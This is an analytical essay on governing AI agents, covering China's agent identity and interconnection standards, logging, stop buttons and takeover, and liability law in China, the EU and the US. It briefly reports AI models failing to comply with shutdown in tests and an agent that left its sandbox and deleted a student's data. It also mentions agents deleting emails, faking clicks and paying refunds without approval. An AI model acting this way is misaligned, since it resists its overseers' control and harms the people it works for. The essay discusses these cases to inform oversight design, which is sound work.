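The seven Chinese documents on connecting agents share the number GB/Z 185-2026. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists their titles, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains their content.

| Number | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185.1-2026 | General architecture | Overall structure of the system |
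| GB/Z 185.2-2026 | Identity code | Format, allocation and management of codes |
| GB/Z 185.3-2026 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| GB/Z 185.4-2026 | Agent description | Describing, publishing and updating an agent's abilities |
| GB/Z 185.5-2026 | Agent discovery | Finding a suitable agent |
| GB/Z 185.6-2026 | Agent interaction | One-to-one, group and mixed exchanges |
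| GB/Z 185.7-2026 | Agent tool invocation | Steps and data formats for calling outside tools |

All seven are guidance documents, not GB/T standards. Zhu Meina, a standards official, said at the 26 June press conference that this status accommodates several technical approaches and leaves room for trial and error (Yan, 2026, *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*). The texts are slightly older than the press conference, since PlusStd's catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates Part 2 to 22 May. An effective date would matter little, because no company has to follow a guidance document. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight documents but names only seven subjects, which match SESEC's list.

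Suppose the travel agency wants its agent to book rooms through the hotels' own agents. The agency first applies to an identity registration service provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. The code is unique to the agent and, like a car's number plate, lets others look the agent up. Because anyone can copy the code, the agent also needs a credential to prove that the code is its own.

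The agency then publishes a description of what its agent can do, and the hotels do the same for theirs. When a customer asks for a room in Shanghai, the agency's agent uses a discovery service to find hotel agents that offer one. A false description could still mislead the agency's agent, because registration identifies an agent but doesn't establish whether it is honest or competent.

Before the two agents exchange anything, each must authenticate the other. The hotel's agent then applies its access rules, which might let the agency's agent see available rooms and prices but not other guests' names. Finally, the agency's agent calls an outside payment tool in the format that Part 7 sets out. The industry ministry wants identity and permission checks at every stage, including payment.

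The registration provider can also suspend, reactivate or revoke an agent's identity. If a thief copies the agent's credential, the agency can report the theft to one provider instead of warning every hotel, as long as the hotels' agents check whether a credential is still valid.

The general architecture gives the customer a small role. The "user domain" starts the task and receives the result, and none of the seven parts is specifically for human approval, so the agency would have to add its own approval step before the payment. The identity code identifies only the agent, so the agency must separately record which customer each booking was for.

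Standards for activity records are also incomplete. Yan reports that the series establishes a mechanism for tracing agents throughout their work, but that standards on auditing agents are still to come. SESEC adds that it is unclear whether these will be mandatory.

The Standardization Administration plans to make the identity code documents mandatory after pilot projects. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code, but this may take longer than SESEC suggests. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that the first batch, in July, had just over 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. In November, Ao Li of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Science and Technology Daily that connections between agents from different organisations and platforms were still in technical validation.

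### Permission passed from one agent to another

TC260 has drafted a security practice guide for companies that provide agent services. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), the guide recommends safeguards for interactions between agents and between agents and outside tools. The draft covers authentication, access control, secure communications, risk management, registration and discovery, and tool calls.

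The consultation lasted only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's August record ends at the closing date. It is unconfirmed whether TC260 has since issued a final version, so the guide is best treated as a draft.

Access control is hardest when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a customer lets the travel agency's agent spend up to 600 yuan on a room. The agent hands the search to a second agent, which asks a third to pay. If either agent fails to pass on the limit, the third may pay 2,000 yuan, even though its identity is valid and the request is genuine and comes from an agent it knows. To prevent this, each agent should be able to pass on no more authority than it received, and the agent that pays should be able to check the customer's original limit.

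MLex's summary lists unauthorised access among the risks that the draft addresses, but mentions no specific rule on passing authority from one agent to another. American engineers are also working on this problem, and the NIST post describes a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry details of the original authorisation from agent to agent and help to narrow the permission at each step.

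Another risk in the draft is "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent generates false information and the next treats it as fact. For example, the search agent might wrongly report that a room has free cancellation. The booking agent relies on this, and the customer loses 600 yuan. Authentication cannot prevent this mistake because it checks the agents' identities, not the accuracy of their information.

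Records can at least show where such a mistake began, if each agent's operator stores what the agent received, from which agent and when. MLex's summary does not list traceability as a separate topic, although traceability requires authentication and registration. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Science and Technology Daily that an agent may keep calling tools, models and other agents during a task, which makes the chain longer than an ordinary internet connection. Wu recommends checks before the task, an audit of the agent's behaviour during it, and tracing and evidence collection afterwards.

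### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has no identity code for individual agents. Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III must register them in an EU database, but this registers the product, not each running copy. The Act relies more on automatic logs of events.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. For an agent that screens job applicants, relevant events would probably include each application opened, each ranking produced and each tool called. The Act does not list these events, so providers have to decide for themselves what to record or follow a harmonised standard.

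Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. An employer that uses a recruitment agent through the provider's website may have none, so it should ensure its contract gives it access. Six months is also rather short, because an applicant who first suspects discrimination a year after applying may find that the logs have been deleted.

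Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act sets stricter logging rules for remote biometric identification, including a requirement that logs identify the people who verified each match. The Act doesn't expressly require this for other high-risk systems, so a recruitment agent's logs could meet Article 12 without naming the employee who approved a rejection.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which do not include ordinary shopping and coding agents. Chinese law is broader in this respect. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators, a term that covers almost any company with an online service, to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. But those logs concern network operation and security incidents, so a company could comply fully without recording why its agent chose a particular hotel.

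### Agent identity at NIST

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

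The most detailed text is a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how access systems should tell agents from people, control what each agent may do, link each agent to the user who delegated the task, and link each action to the agent that took it.

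The draft paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions. They ask how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be. They also ask whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how to tie an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. They look for answers mainly in existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password.

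The project would begin with agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and most of the systems it uses. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now. The Chinese documents are meant for the harder case in which, for example, a travel agency's agent connects to a hotel's agent for the first time, but they have been tested little at scale.

The comment period for the paper closed on 2 April. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the blog post on identity also draws on the comments. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI". In November 2026 the centre was still collecting comments and had not published the practice guide it plans as the final product.

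### Watching agents and watching their users

A national identity system for agents could also be used to monitor the people who use them. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the state broadcaster described a unified identity framework for all AI agents. A personal agent's activity can reveal where its user travels, what they buy and which doctor they see. A person who searches for a banned book through an agent would have good reason to worry about who can see the request.

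China's existing laws make the worry more serious. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security bodies with investigations, and many online services must verify their users' real identities. Critics raised a similar objection to the voluntary national online identity service that began in July 2025, fearing that the government could track people across websites. Officials said the service would let people give less personal data to companies.

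How much an agent's code reveals about a user depends on whether each user's copy of the agent has its own code. If it does, the code is almost as revealing as a phone number. A single code shared by all users of a phone assistant reveals nothing about any one of them. The 2,000 codes issued in July went to agents in key industries, which suggests that business agents are getting codes first, but a mandatory standard could extend codes to personal agents.

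The industry ministry describes central services for authentication, discovery and message routing. If every agent must contact a central service before each exchange, the service's operator can see who deals with whom, even without reading the messages. Agents could instead check each other's credentials directly and periodically download a list of revoked ones. This would still stop an agent with a stolen credential, though with some delay, and would leave no central record of each contact.

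The case for identity codes is still strong. A customer who loses money to a fake hotel agent needs to find out who ran it, and an honest hotel needs a way to show that its agent is genuine. NIST's specialists also want every agent to have a unique identifier tied to its operator, so the idea doesn't depend on a wish to monitor citizens. However, NIST is not proposing a national register.

Researchers are also looking for ways to identify agents without a central authority. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, point out that existing identity systems assume central enrolment and long-lasting identifiers, which suit agents poorly because companies create them on demand and move them between platforms. They propose "trustless" authentication, in which agents need no prior trust in each other. This would make it harder for one body to track everyone, but it might also make it harder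 for a cheated customer to find the company responsible, unless someone trustworthy has checked who is behind each agent.

On balance, security and accountability justify a code that can be traced to the company responsible for an agent, but not a central record of everything the agent does for its user. The objection would be much weaker if the mandatory version let personal agents share a code, kept contact records out of the registry and required a court order to look up a user. A court order requirement seems unlikely, since Chinese police generally don't need a court's permission to obtain data from companies.

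### What an approval record proves

Suppose the travel agency's log shows that an employee called Chen approved a refund of 4,000 yuan at 14:03. If the system is secure, this proves that somebody used Chen's login to approve the refund at that time, but not that Chen was at the keyboard, read the request or understood it.

Approvals given out of habit are even weaker evidence. The NIST post compares them to attacks that send someone repeated login prompts until the person accepts one, and warns that such approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

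Records are therefore better at exposing poor oversight than at proving good oversight. If Chen approved 300 refunds in ten minutes, Chen could not have read them properly. If each approval took a minute, Chen may have read every request or may have been doing something else. The log is more useful if it also shows what information was on Chen's screen and how often Chen refused a request. An employee who refused twelve refunds out of 300, with sensible reasons, was clearly reading at least some of them. These details will also matter if someone later has to decide whether Chen or the agency was at fault.

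A log's reliability also depends on who writes it. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep tamper-proof records of their actions and intentions. Tamper-proofing prevents changes to an entry after the agent has written it, but doesn't make the entry true. An agent could conceal an action by leaving it out, so the payment system should record payments itself. An agent's account of its intentions is even weaker evidence, because the model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did.

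Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that the company records its agents' data access, tool calls and task execution from start to finish. Such a log is most useful when someone compares it with other records. For example, if a travel agency's agent pays a refund without asking for approval, there is no approval record, and the agency would discover this only by comparing the bank's list of payments with its own list of approvals.

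## Interrupting an agent, taking over and shutting it down

Stopping an AI agent can prevent harm or cause it, depending on what the agent is doing at the time. A travel agency that finds unapproved refunds on its bank statement will want to stop its agent before it issues more. But suppose the agent is supposed to move a tour group from one Shanghai hotel to another, and has cancelled eighteen of the thirty old rooms when an employee notices that the new hotel is in Suzhou. If the employee switches the agent off and nobody replaces the cancelled rooms, eighteen travellers will have nowhere to sleep in Shanghai.

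The employee could intervene in four ways. Pausing the agent prevents new steps but keeps its record of the task, so that it can continue later. Undoing reverses steps the agent has already taken, in this case by booking the eighteen rooms again. Taking over means that the employee finishes the job personally. Shutting down stops the agent entirely, and the agency would normally cancel its logins too, so that nobody can restart it with the same access. Here the employee should probably pause the agent at once, take over and rebook the rooms, and shut the agent down only if it is likely to repeat the mistake.

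### What Chinese texts require for each act

Chinese documents have terms for all four acts, but mostly apply them to AI in general. The 2021 Ethical Norms include a right to halt (中止) an AI system but do not specify what happens to a half-finished task.

The January 2026 draft guide from TC260's secretariat is more practical. It advises organisations to consider, at the planning stage, how an AI application could affect life and property, and then to plan for one-click takeover (一键接管), version rollback (版本回退) and emergency shutdown (紧急关停), so that people can step in quickly and limit the damage in extreme situations. After a major incident, operators should be able to shut the service down or switch to a backup. Where AI and people share a physical space, the operator should provide an off switch that is easy to use by hand, in case the machine gets out of control.

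Version rollback is the draft's closest equivalent to undoing an agent's actions, but it restores only the software. If a faulty update made the agent confuse Shanghai with Suzhou, rolling it back would stop the agent from repeating the mistake, but the agency would still have to find eighteen rooms to replace those booked in the wrong city.

Unlike a button, a circuit breaker (熔断), which TC260 suggested in its 2025 framework, usually trips automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. The agency's payment system could, for example, block the agent after twenty refunds in an hour. Good thresholds are hard to choose, as China's stock exchanges found in January 2016. Under their new circuit breaker, a 5% fall in the main index paused trading for fifteen minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the exchanges closed early twice in four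 days, and the regulator suspended the mechanism. An agent's circuit breaker won't cause a rush like this, but if it trips too often, it will leave work unfinished and tempt staff to disable it.

TC260 addressed controllability again in its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0, a practice guide of 19 May 2026. It calls for mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, and for people to remain able to judge, supervise, intervene and correct in key processes. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guide creates no new rules. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), so it probably describes arrangements that large Chinese companies consider feasible.

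The guide divides this work between developers, providers and users. Controllability is the seventh of its nine principles, which SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) renders as "Control Remains with Humans". Under the guide, developers should make their applications transparent, controllable and traceable, and providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up emergency intervention mechanisms. A right to opt out may be weaker than a right to halt the agent, because a customer could leave a service while its agent goes on cancelling hotel bookings. SESEC also reads the guide as putting national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being. A provider that follows these priorities might prepare for public emergencies before it gives each customer a way to stop its agent.

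MLex calls the last stage in TC260's July guidelines on agents "suspension", while USITO calls it "decommissioning". A company should distinguish between the two, because a suspended agent needs its memory and accounts to resume work, while a decommissioned one should lose both.

On 30 November 2026, a subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee issued guidelines, for reference only, on intelligent robot research. People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) reports that people must have the necessary ability to intervene in a robot's decisions and actions and must keep final control over them. Researchers should match their risk assessment and design to the potential harm.

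The January draft does not specify how quickly a takeover or shutdown must work, or what should happen if nobody responds. Chinese standards for cars cover both more fully.

### How a car hands back control

China's recommended standard GB/T 40429-2021 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, combined driver assistance (组合驾驶辅助), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person behind the wheel becomes a "fallback user", who may stop watching the road but must respond when the system requests a takeover.

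At level 3, when the system detects that it will soon leave the conditions it can handle, it signals the fallback user to take over and keeps driving for a time so that they can. If the person doesn't respond, the system must act to reduce the risk, for example by slowing down and stopping. At level 4, the system can reach a safe stop without relying on anyone in the car.

GB/T 40429 does not specify a handover time, since its purpose is to classify systems. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which does not bind China, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins its emergency stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

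A fatal crash in Anhui province in March 2025 shows that a level 2 driver can have authority over the system throughout but too little time to avoid a collision. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with driver assistance on when it approached a stretch of motorway under repair. According to Xiaomi's timeline, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier within the next three seconds, and three people died.

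The industry ministry then tightened its approach to driver monitoring. Minutes that circulated in the Chinese press after a ministry meeting in April 2025 set a limit of 60 seconds without hands on the wheel. After that, the car should reduce the risk by slowing down, switching on its hazard lights or pulling over. This measure could detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but 60 seconds is too long for it to have helped in Anhui.

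In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard on combined driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. Under the draft, the system must check both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking, since a person can hold the wheel while reading a phone. It must give an inattentive driver increasingly strong warnings and stop the car if the driver still doesn't respond. The ministry has also worked on a mandatory safety standard for higher levels of automated driving.

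In December 2025 the ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one from Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and one from Arcfox for Beijing at up to 80. Both may use the Level 3 function only on designated roads. Since January 2026, a binding standard on data recording, GB 44497-2024, has required new models to record when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

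### What carries over to software agents

An agent can follow the same sequence as a level 3 car. It should ask for help before it reaches its limit, just as the car should ask before it reaches roadworks. It should then give the person time to respond and have a safe default if nobody does. The travel agency's agent could notice that the new hotel's address doesn't match the tour programme, ask an employee about it, and keep the eighteen old rooms booked until it gets an answer.

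The agency could also apply the idea of driver monitoring to the employee in charge of an agent. If that employee has logged out or ignored the last three messages, the agent should not start anything it can't finish or reverse alone. Few companies are likely to want cameras that track their employees' eyes, but the agency can instead require the employee to answer a message before the agent starts a long task.

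A car's fallback user is already in the driver's seat, but an agent's supervisor may be asleep, in a meeting or overseeing twenty other agents, so ten seconds would be too little time to take over. An employee who takes over the hotel task has to read which rooms the agent cancelled, which it booked and what it told the guests, which could easily take ten minutes. The agent should therefore keep a short, current list of finished and unfinished steps. As with other activity records, the entries should come from payment and booking systems where possible.

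Agents also differ from cars in their safe default. A car with no driver is usually safer stopped on the hard shoulder than moving, although stopping in a live lane can be dangerous. An agent interrupted partway through a hotel booking has no equivalent default. The safest place to stop depends on the task, and someone has to choose it in advance.

Database engineers have dealt with part of this problem for decades. A bank's software treats a transfer between two accounts as one transaction that happens completely or not at all, so money never leaves one account without reaching the other. When a task involves several companies, engineers instead pair each step with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. Compensation may fail or cost money. For example, the hotel may have sold the eighteen rooms to someone else or charge more for them.

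Changing the order of an agent's steps can reduce the damage from an interruption. If the agent books all thirty new rooms before it cancels any old ones, an employee can stop it at any point and every traveller will still have a room. The agency might pay for some rooms twice, but that is much easier to fix. Developers could likewise leave the irreversible step until last in many other tasks.

### Stop buttons and fail-safes in EU and US rules

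Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to the safe stop required of cars. The provider must supply a high-risk AI system so that the overseer can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and the system must then halt in a safe state. This last condition is the most valuable, because a button that stopped an emergency department's triage software but left patients without any order of priority would not meet the requirement.

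The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a triage agent, it could mean that the latest ranking stays on the screen with a clear warning that it is out of date, while nurses assess new patients themselves. The provider can build the warning, but the hospital has to make sure that the nurses can take over. Under Article 15, systems may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

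The US memorandum M-25-21 is looser. Agencies must ensure, where practicable, that high-impact AI has an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The fail-safe need not involve a person. For a benefits agent, it could be a rule that sends every case to a caseworker when the software fails, so that nobody loses payments automatically. This suits agents that work faster than people can react, but the memorandum sets no test for an "appropriate" fail-safe, and the words "where practicable" allow agencies to go without one if it is impracticable.

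The US Defense Department has more specific rules for weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot, but a weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The directive also incorporates the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

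The rule on time and area would work well for office agents, which could likewise stop or ask the user when a task takes longer or spreads further than the user intended. But the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover military hacking agents, the software most like civilian coding agents.

| Text | Who or what intervenes | Required result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
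| TC260 secretariat's January 2026 draft | The operator, through one-click takeover, rollback or emergency shutdown | Quick intervention that limits losses | Voluntary draft |
| GB/T 40429-2021, level 3 | The fallback user; the car itself if the user doesn't respond | Takeover, or action to reduce the risk | Recommended |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer, through a stop button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state | Binding from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III |
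| M-25-21 | Fail-safe, automatic or human | Minimal risk of significant harm | Binding on agencies, where practicable |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operator, or the weapon's own limits | End of the engagement, or a request for operator input | Binding on the US military |

### Why a stop button can fall short

The most obvious limit of a stop button is speed. If a faulty agent pays a 200-yuan refund every second and an employee needs five minutes to notice and press the button, the agent will pay 300 refunds, worth 60,000 yuan. If the payment system accepts only ten refunds a minute, the same delay costs 10,000 yuan. Slowing the agent down may therefore save more money than improving the button, at least for actions that rarely need to be fast.

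An accident at the American trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 shows how attempts to stop a program and undo a software change can fail together. The firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but the eighth still ran old code, which began sending out unwanted orders. Staff did not know the cause and removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made matters worse by activating the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was far simpler than an AI agent, and the people trying to stop it were professionals who understood the market.

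Knight owned all eight servers, but an agent may have started a copy on a rented machine, scheduled a job to run later or handed part of its task to another company's agent. A button that ends one program would not stop any of these. The problem is larger for the models behind agents. TC260 warns in Framework 3.0 that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open model, since anyone may have downloaded it. A developer that finds a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

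Cancelling an agent's credentials often works better than ending its program, because every copy that relies on them loses access. The agency could ask its bank and the hotels to reject the agent's requests, wherever they come from. This will not recall a payment the bank has already sent. It also requires each agent to have its own credentials, since cancelling a login shared with an employee would also lock out the employee, who might be rebooking the rooms.

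Stopping an agent can disrupt other agents that depend on it. If a warehouse agent halts while moving parts, the production agent may wait for deliveries that never come, or order parts that the factory already has. For groups of robots and connected vehicles, TC260 describes how one machine's failure can spread and cause system-wide paralysis. Shutting down one member could have the same effect if the others treat the lack of messages from it as normal. They need a clear message that it has stopped and a rule for what to do next.

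The January draft covers this danger for a service that is being retired, and warns that an abrupt stop (骤停) could harm people, property or society. In an emergency there is no time to move users elsewhere first, so a backup service is essential. But a backup built on the same model may have the same fault. For the travel agency, the most reliable backup is probably a few employees who still know how to book a hotel room and have the hotels' phone numbers.

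TC260 lists interruptibility among the challenges in Framework 3.0, and some AI models have not complied with shutdown in tests. A stop button should therefore work without the model's cooperation, using a system the agent cannot change to cut off its computing power, network connection or access to accounts. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called for an emergency shutdown safeguard and also urges organisations to use sandboxing and tightly managed access to limit what agents can do.

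The centre also recommends working out failure scenarios in advance. The travel agency could rehearse them by stopping its agent at random points in practice bookings, then checking who still has a room and how long an employee needs to finish the job. If the employee needs twenty minutes, the agency should not let the agent start moving a tour group twenty minutes before the office closes.

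## Who answers when a supervised agent causes harm

If the travel agency stops its agent too late and eighteen travellers have to pay for a more expensive hotel, the agency will probably have to reimburse them, because their contracts are with the agency and not with the company that supplied the agent. It is less clear whether the agency can recover the money from that company, or from the employee on duty. China's documents on agents describe what each party should do to prevent harm, but compensation still depends mostly on the Civil Code of 2021, which predates agents of this kind.

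### Responsibilities at each stage

In principle 1.3 of Framework 3.0, TC260 assigns separate safety responsibilities to model and algorithm developers, service providers and users. Section 5 instead divides its guidance by activity: developing models, building and deploying applications, operating and managing them, and using them. Version 1.0 addressed its guidelines to types of people, such as developers and the general public.

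Guidance organized by activity suits agents because one company often carries out several of the activities. A travel agency that connects a bought model to its payment system is building an application. It then operates the agent, and its staff use it. Three of the four parts therefore apply to the agency, even though it might think of itself as only a customer of the model's developer.

TC260 warns that an AI system's errors are hard to attribute when its reasoning is opaque, and that if responsibility for robots is unclear, there may be no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident. Because TC260's framework is voluntary, it cannot create a right to compensation.

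The Implementation Opinions leave providers and users to settle much of the division of responsibility by agreement. According to the briefing on the policy, they also encourage industry bodies to rate companies' credit and discipline those that advertise falsely or hide defects. These measures may deter dishonest providers but do not compensate their customers. According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, responsibility is the least mature part of China's agent governance, which seems right.

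### Principal responsibility and civil liability

Chinese regulators expect companies to bear "principal responsibility" (主体责任), meaning that a company must organise its own compliance rather than wait for an inspector to find problems. The term is common in workplace safety and internet regulation. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, require providers to take principal responsibility for the security of their algorithms and to have internal reviews and emergency plans.

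CCTV describes a system under Framework 3.0 in which the government supervises and companies bear primary responsibility (企业主责), supported by industry self-discipline and public scrutiny. Companies should improve their internal management so that they can discover, locate and deal with problems.

A company owes principal responsibility to the state and civil liability to the person it harmed. If the travel agency has no emergency plan where a binding rule requires one, a regulator can order it to write one or fine it, even if every traveller got a room. A traveller who lost a room can claim compensation whether or not a regulator gets involved. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, a fine doesn't cancel the compensation, and if the company can't afford both, it must pay the compensation first.

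The two can still influence each other. If regulators measure companies against Framework 3.0, as Wen Yuheng suggests in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a judge could also use it to decide what a careful company would have done, although no rule requires this.

### What Chinese civil law already provides

An agent cannot pay damages. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told a computing conference in October 2026 that responsibility must ultimately rest with the people, organisations and platforms behind the agent (Li, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, China Youth Daily).

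In China, liability depends on fault by default. Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, someone who carelessly or deliberately harms another person's rights must compensate them. The victim would have to show fault, for instance that the travel agency let its agent cancel any number of rooms without a check. Liability without fault applies only where a law specifically provides for it.

Product liability is the most important example. Under Articles 1202 and 1203, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against its producer or seller without proving that the producer was careless. Chinese law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale, and it is unclear whether this includes an agent that runs on a provider's servers. It is easier to argue that product liability covers an agent preinstalled on a phone, because the phone is certainly a product. According to Xinhua,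 the industry ministry's November notice also treats the agent's execution of tasks as part of managing the device, but this does not settle the civil law question.

The most relevant Chinese judgment so far seems to be a December 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court about a chatbot. A user surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about a campus. The chatbot then generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan, and the court rejected the claim. It held that the AI was not a legal person and that its promise was not a declaration by the company. The court treated the chatbot as a service, applied fault-based liability and found that the provider had taken reasonable care.

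A purchase by an agent raises a different question, because the user has asked the agent to deal with others. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, contracts made through an automated information system bind the party using that system. The drafters probably had simpler software in mind, but the wording fits an agent that places an order, or a shop's agent that agrees to refund a customer. The Hangzhou judgment therefore might not release shops from every promise their agents make.

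### What Chinese lawyers dispute

#### The agent's act and the user's

A Wuhan University law professor argues in a Yicai opinion piece that an authorised agent's acts should count as the user's own. Under Article 162 of the Civil Code, a representative's acts within the authority granted take effect for the person represented. By analogy, an agent's searches, clicks and orders within the user's account would count as the user's. The best argument for this view is that the shop can see only an order from a genuine account. If users could disown any purchase they regretted, many shops would refuse to deal with agents.

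The professor accepts that an agent represents its user only within limits. An instruction to buy a rail ticket covers searching, choosing a seat, ordering and paying, but not reading the user's messages or photos. When an agent invents instructions and fakes clicks on advertisements, this is fraud and no longer representation. Opponents of attributing an agent's acts to its user have their strongest case here, because the user neither wanted the fraud nor could practically have prevented it.

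In a harder case from Li's report, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data. The student had set a clear limit, so it would be odd to say that they chose to delete the files.

#### Strict liability for providers

Yang Lixin, a civil law scholar at Renmin University, supports applying product liability to AI products. The strongest argument for applying it to agents is that a user cannot inspect the model, while the provider can test it, limit its permissions and spread the cost of rare accidents across all its customers. A victim who must prove a specific mistake in the provider's development work may never succeed.

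Wang Liming, of the same university, favours fault-based liability as the general rule for generative AI. A kettle has few uses, and its maker can test them all, but a general-purpose agent may receive any request on any computer. There is often no agreed standard for a correct result. Strict liability could lead providers to remove useful functions and small developers to leave the market.

A presumption of fault would be a sensible compromise for most losses. The provider would pay unless it proved it had taken proper care, and it usually has the records to do so. China's Personal Information Protection Law already works this way when a company's handling of personal data causes harm. But Article 1165 of the Civil Code allows a presumption of fault only where a law provides for one, so courts cannot introduce one for agents on their own. The case for strict liability is stronger for injuries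 and damaged property.

#### Approval as a transfer of risk

Providers can argue that a user who approves an action accepts the result. If the screen shows a non-refundable room on the wrong date and the traveller confirms it, the traveller was in the best position to notice the mistake. Making the provider pay would give users little reason to check the details before confirming.

Whether approval shifts the loss to the user depends on what the user saw. A traveller who approves "hotel in Shanghai, within budget" has not approved a hotel in Suzhou. Approval also need not shift the whole loss. Article 1173 of China's Civil Code lets a court reduce compensation where the victim shares the fault, so the traveller might bear a third of the loss and the provider the rest. The Code's rule on voluntary assumption of risk, Article 1176, covers only risky cultural and sports activities, so a provider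 can hardly apply it to an approval given on a phone.

Providers can't safely rely on their user agreements either. Article 497 invalidates standard terms that unreasonably reduce the provider's liability or increase the user's. Article 506 invalidates any clause that excludes liability for personal injury, or for property loss that a party causes deliberately or through gross negligence.

### Liability in the EU

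The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, with fines for breaches, but it gives victims no general right to compensation. They have to sue under national law or under the EU's rules on defective products.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, while Chinese lawyers are still debating whether it is one. A manufacturer can be liable without fault for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

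Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes. In the case Cui reported, where OpenClaw deleted emails from an executive's mailbox, a claim would depend partly on whether the emails were private. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it.

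In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for financial loss still depend on the civil law of the 27 member states.

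### Liability in the US

American agency law does not treat software as a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

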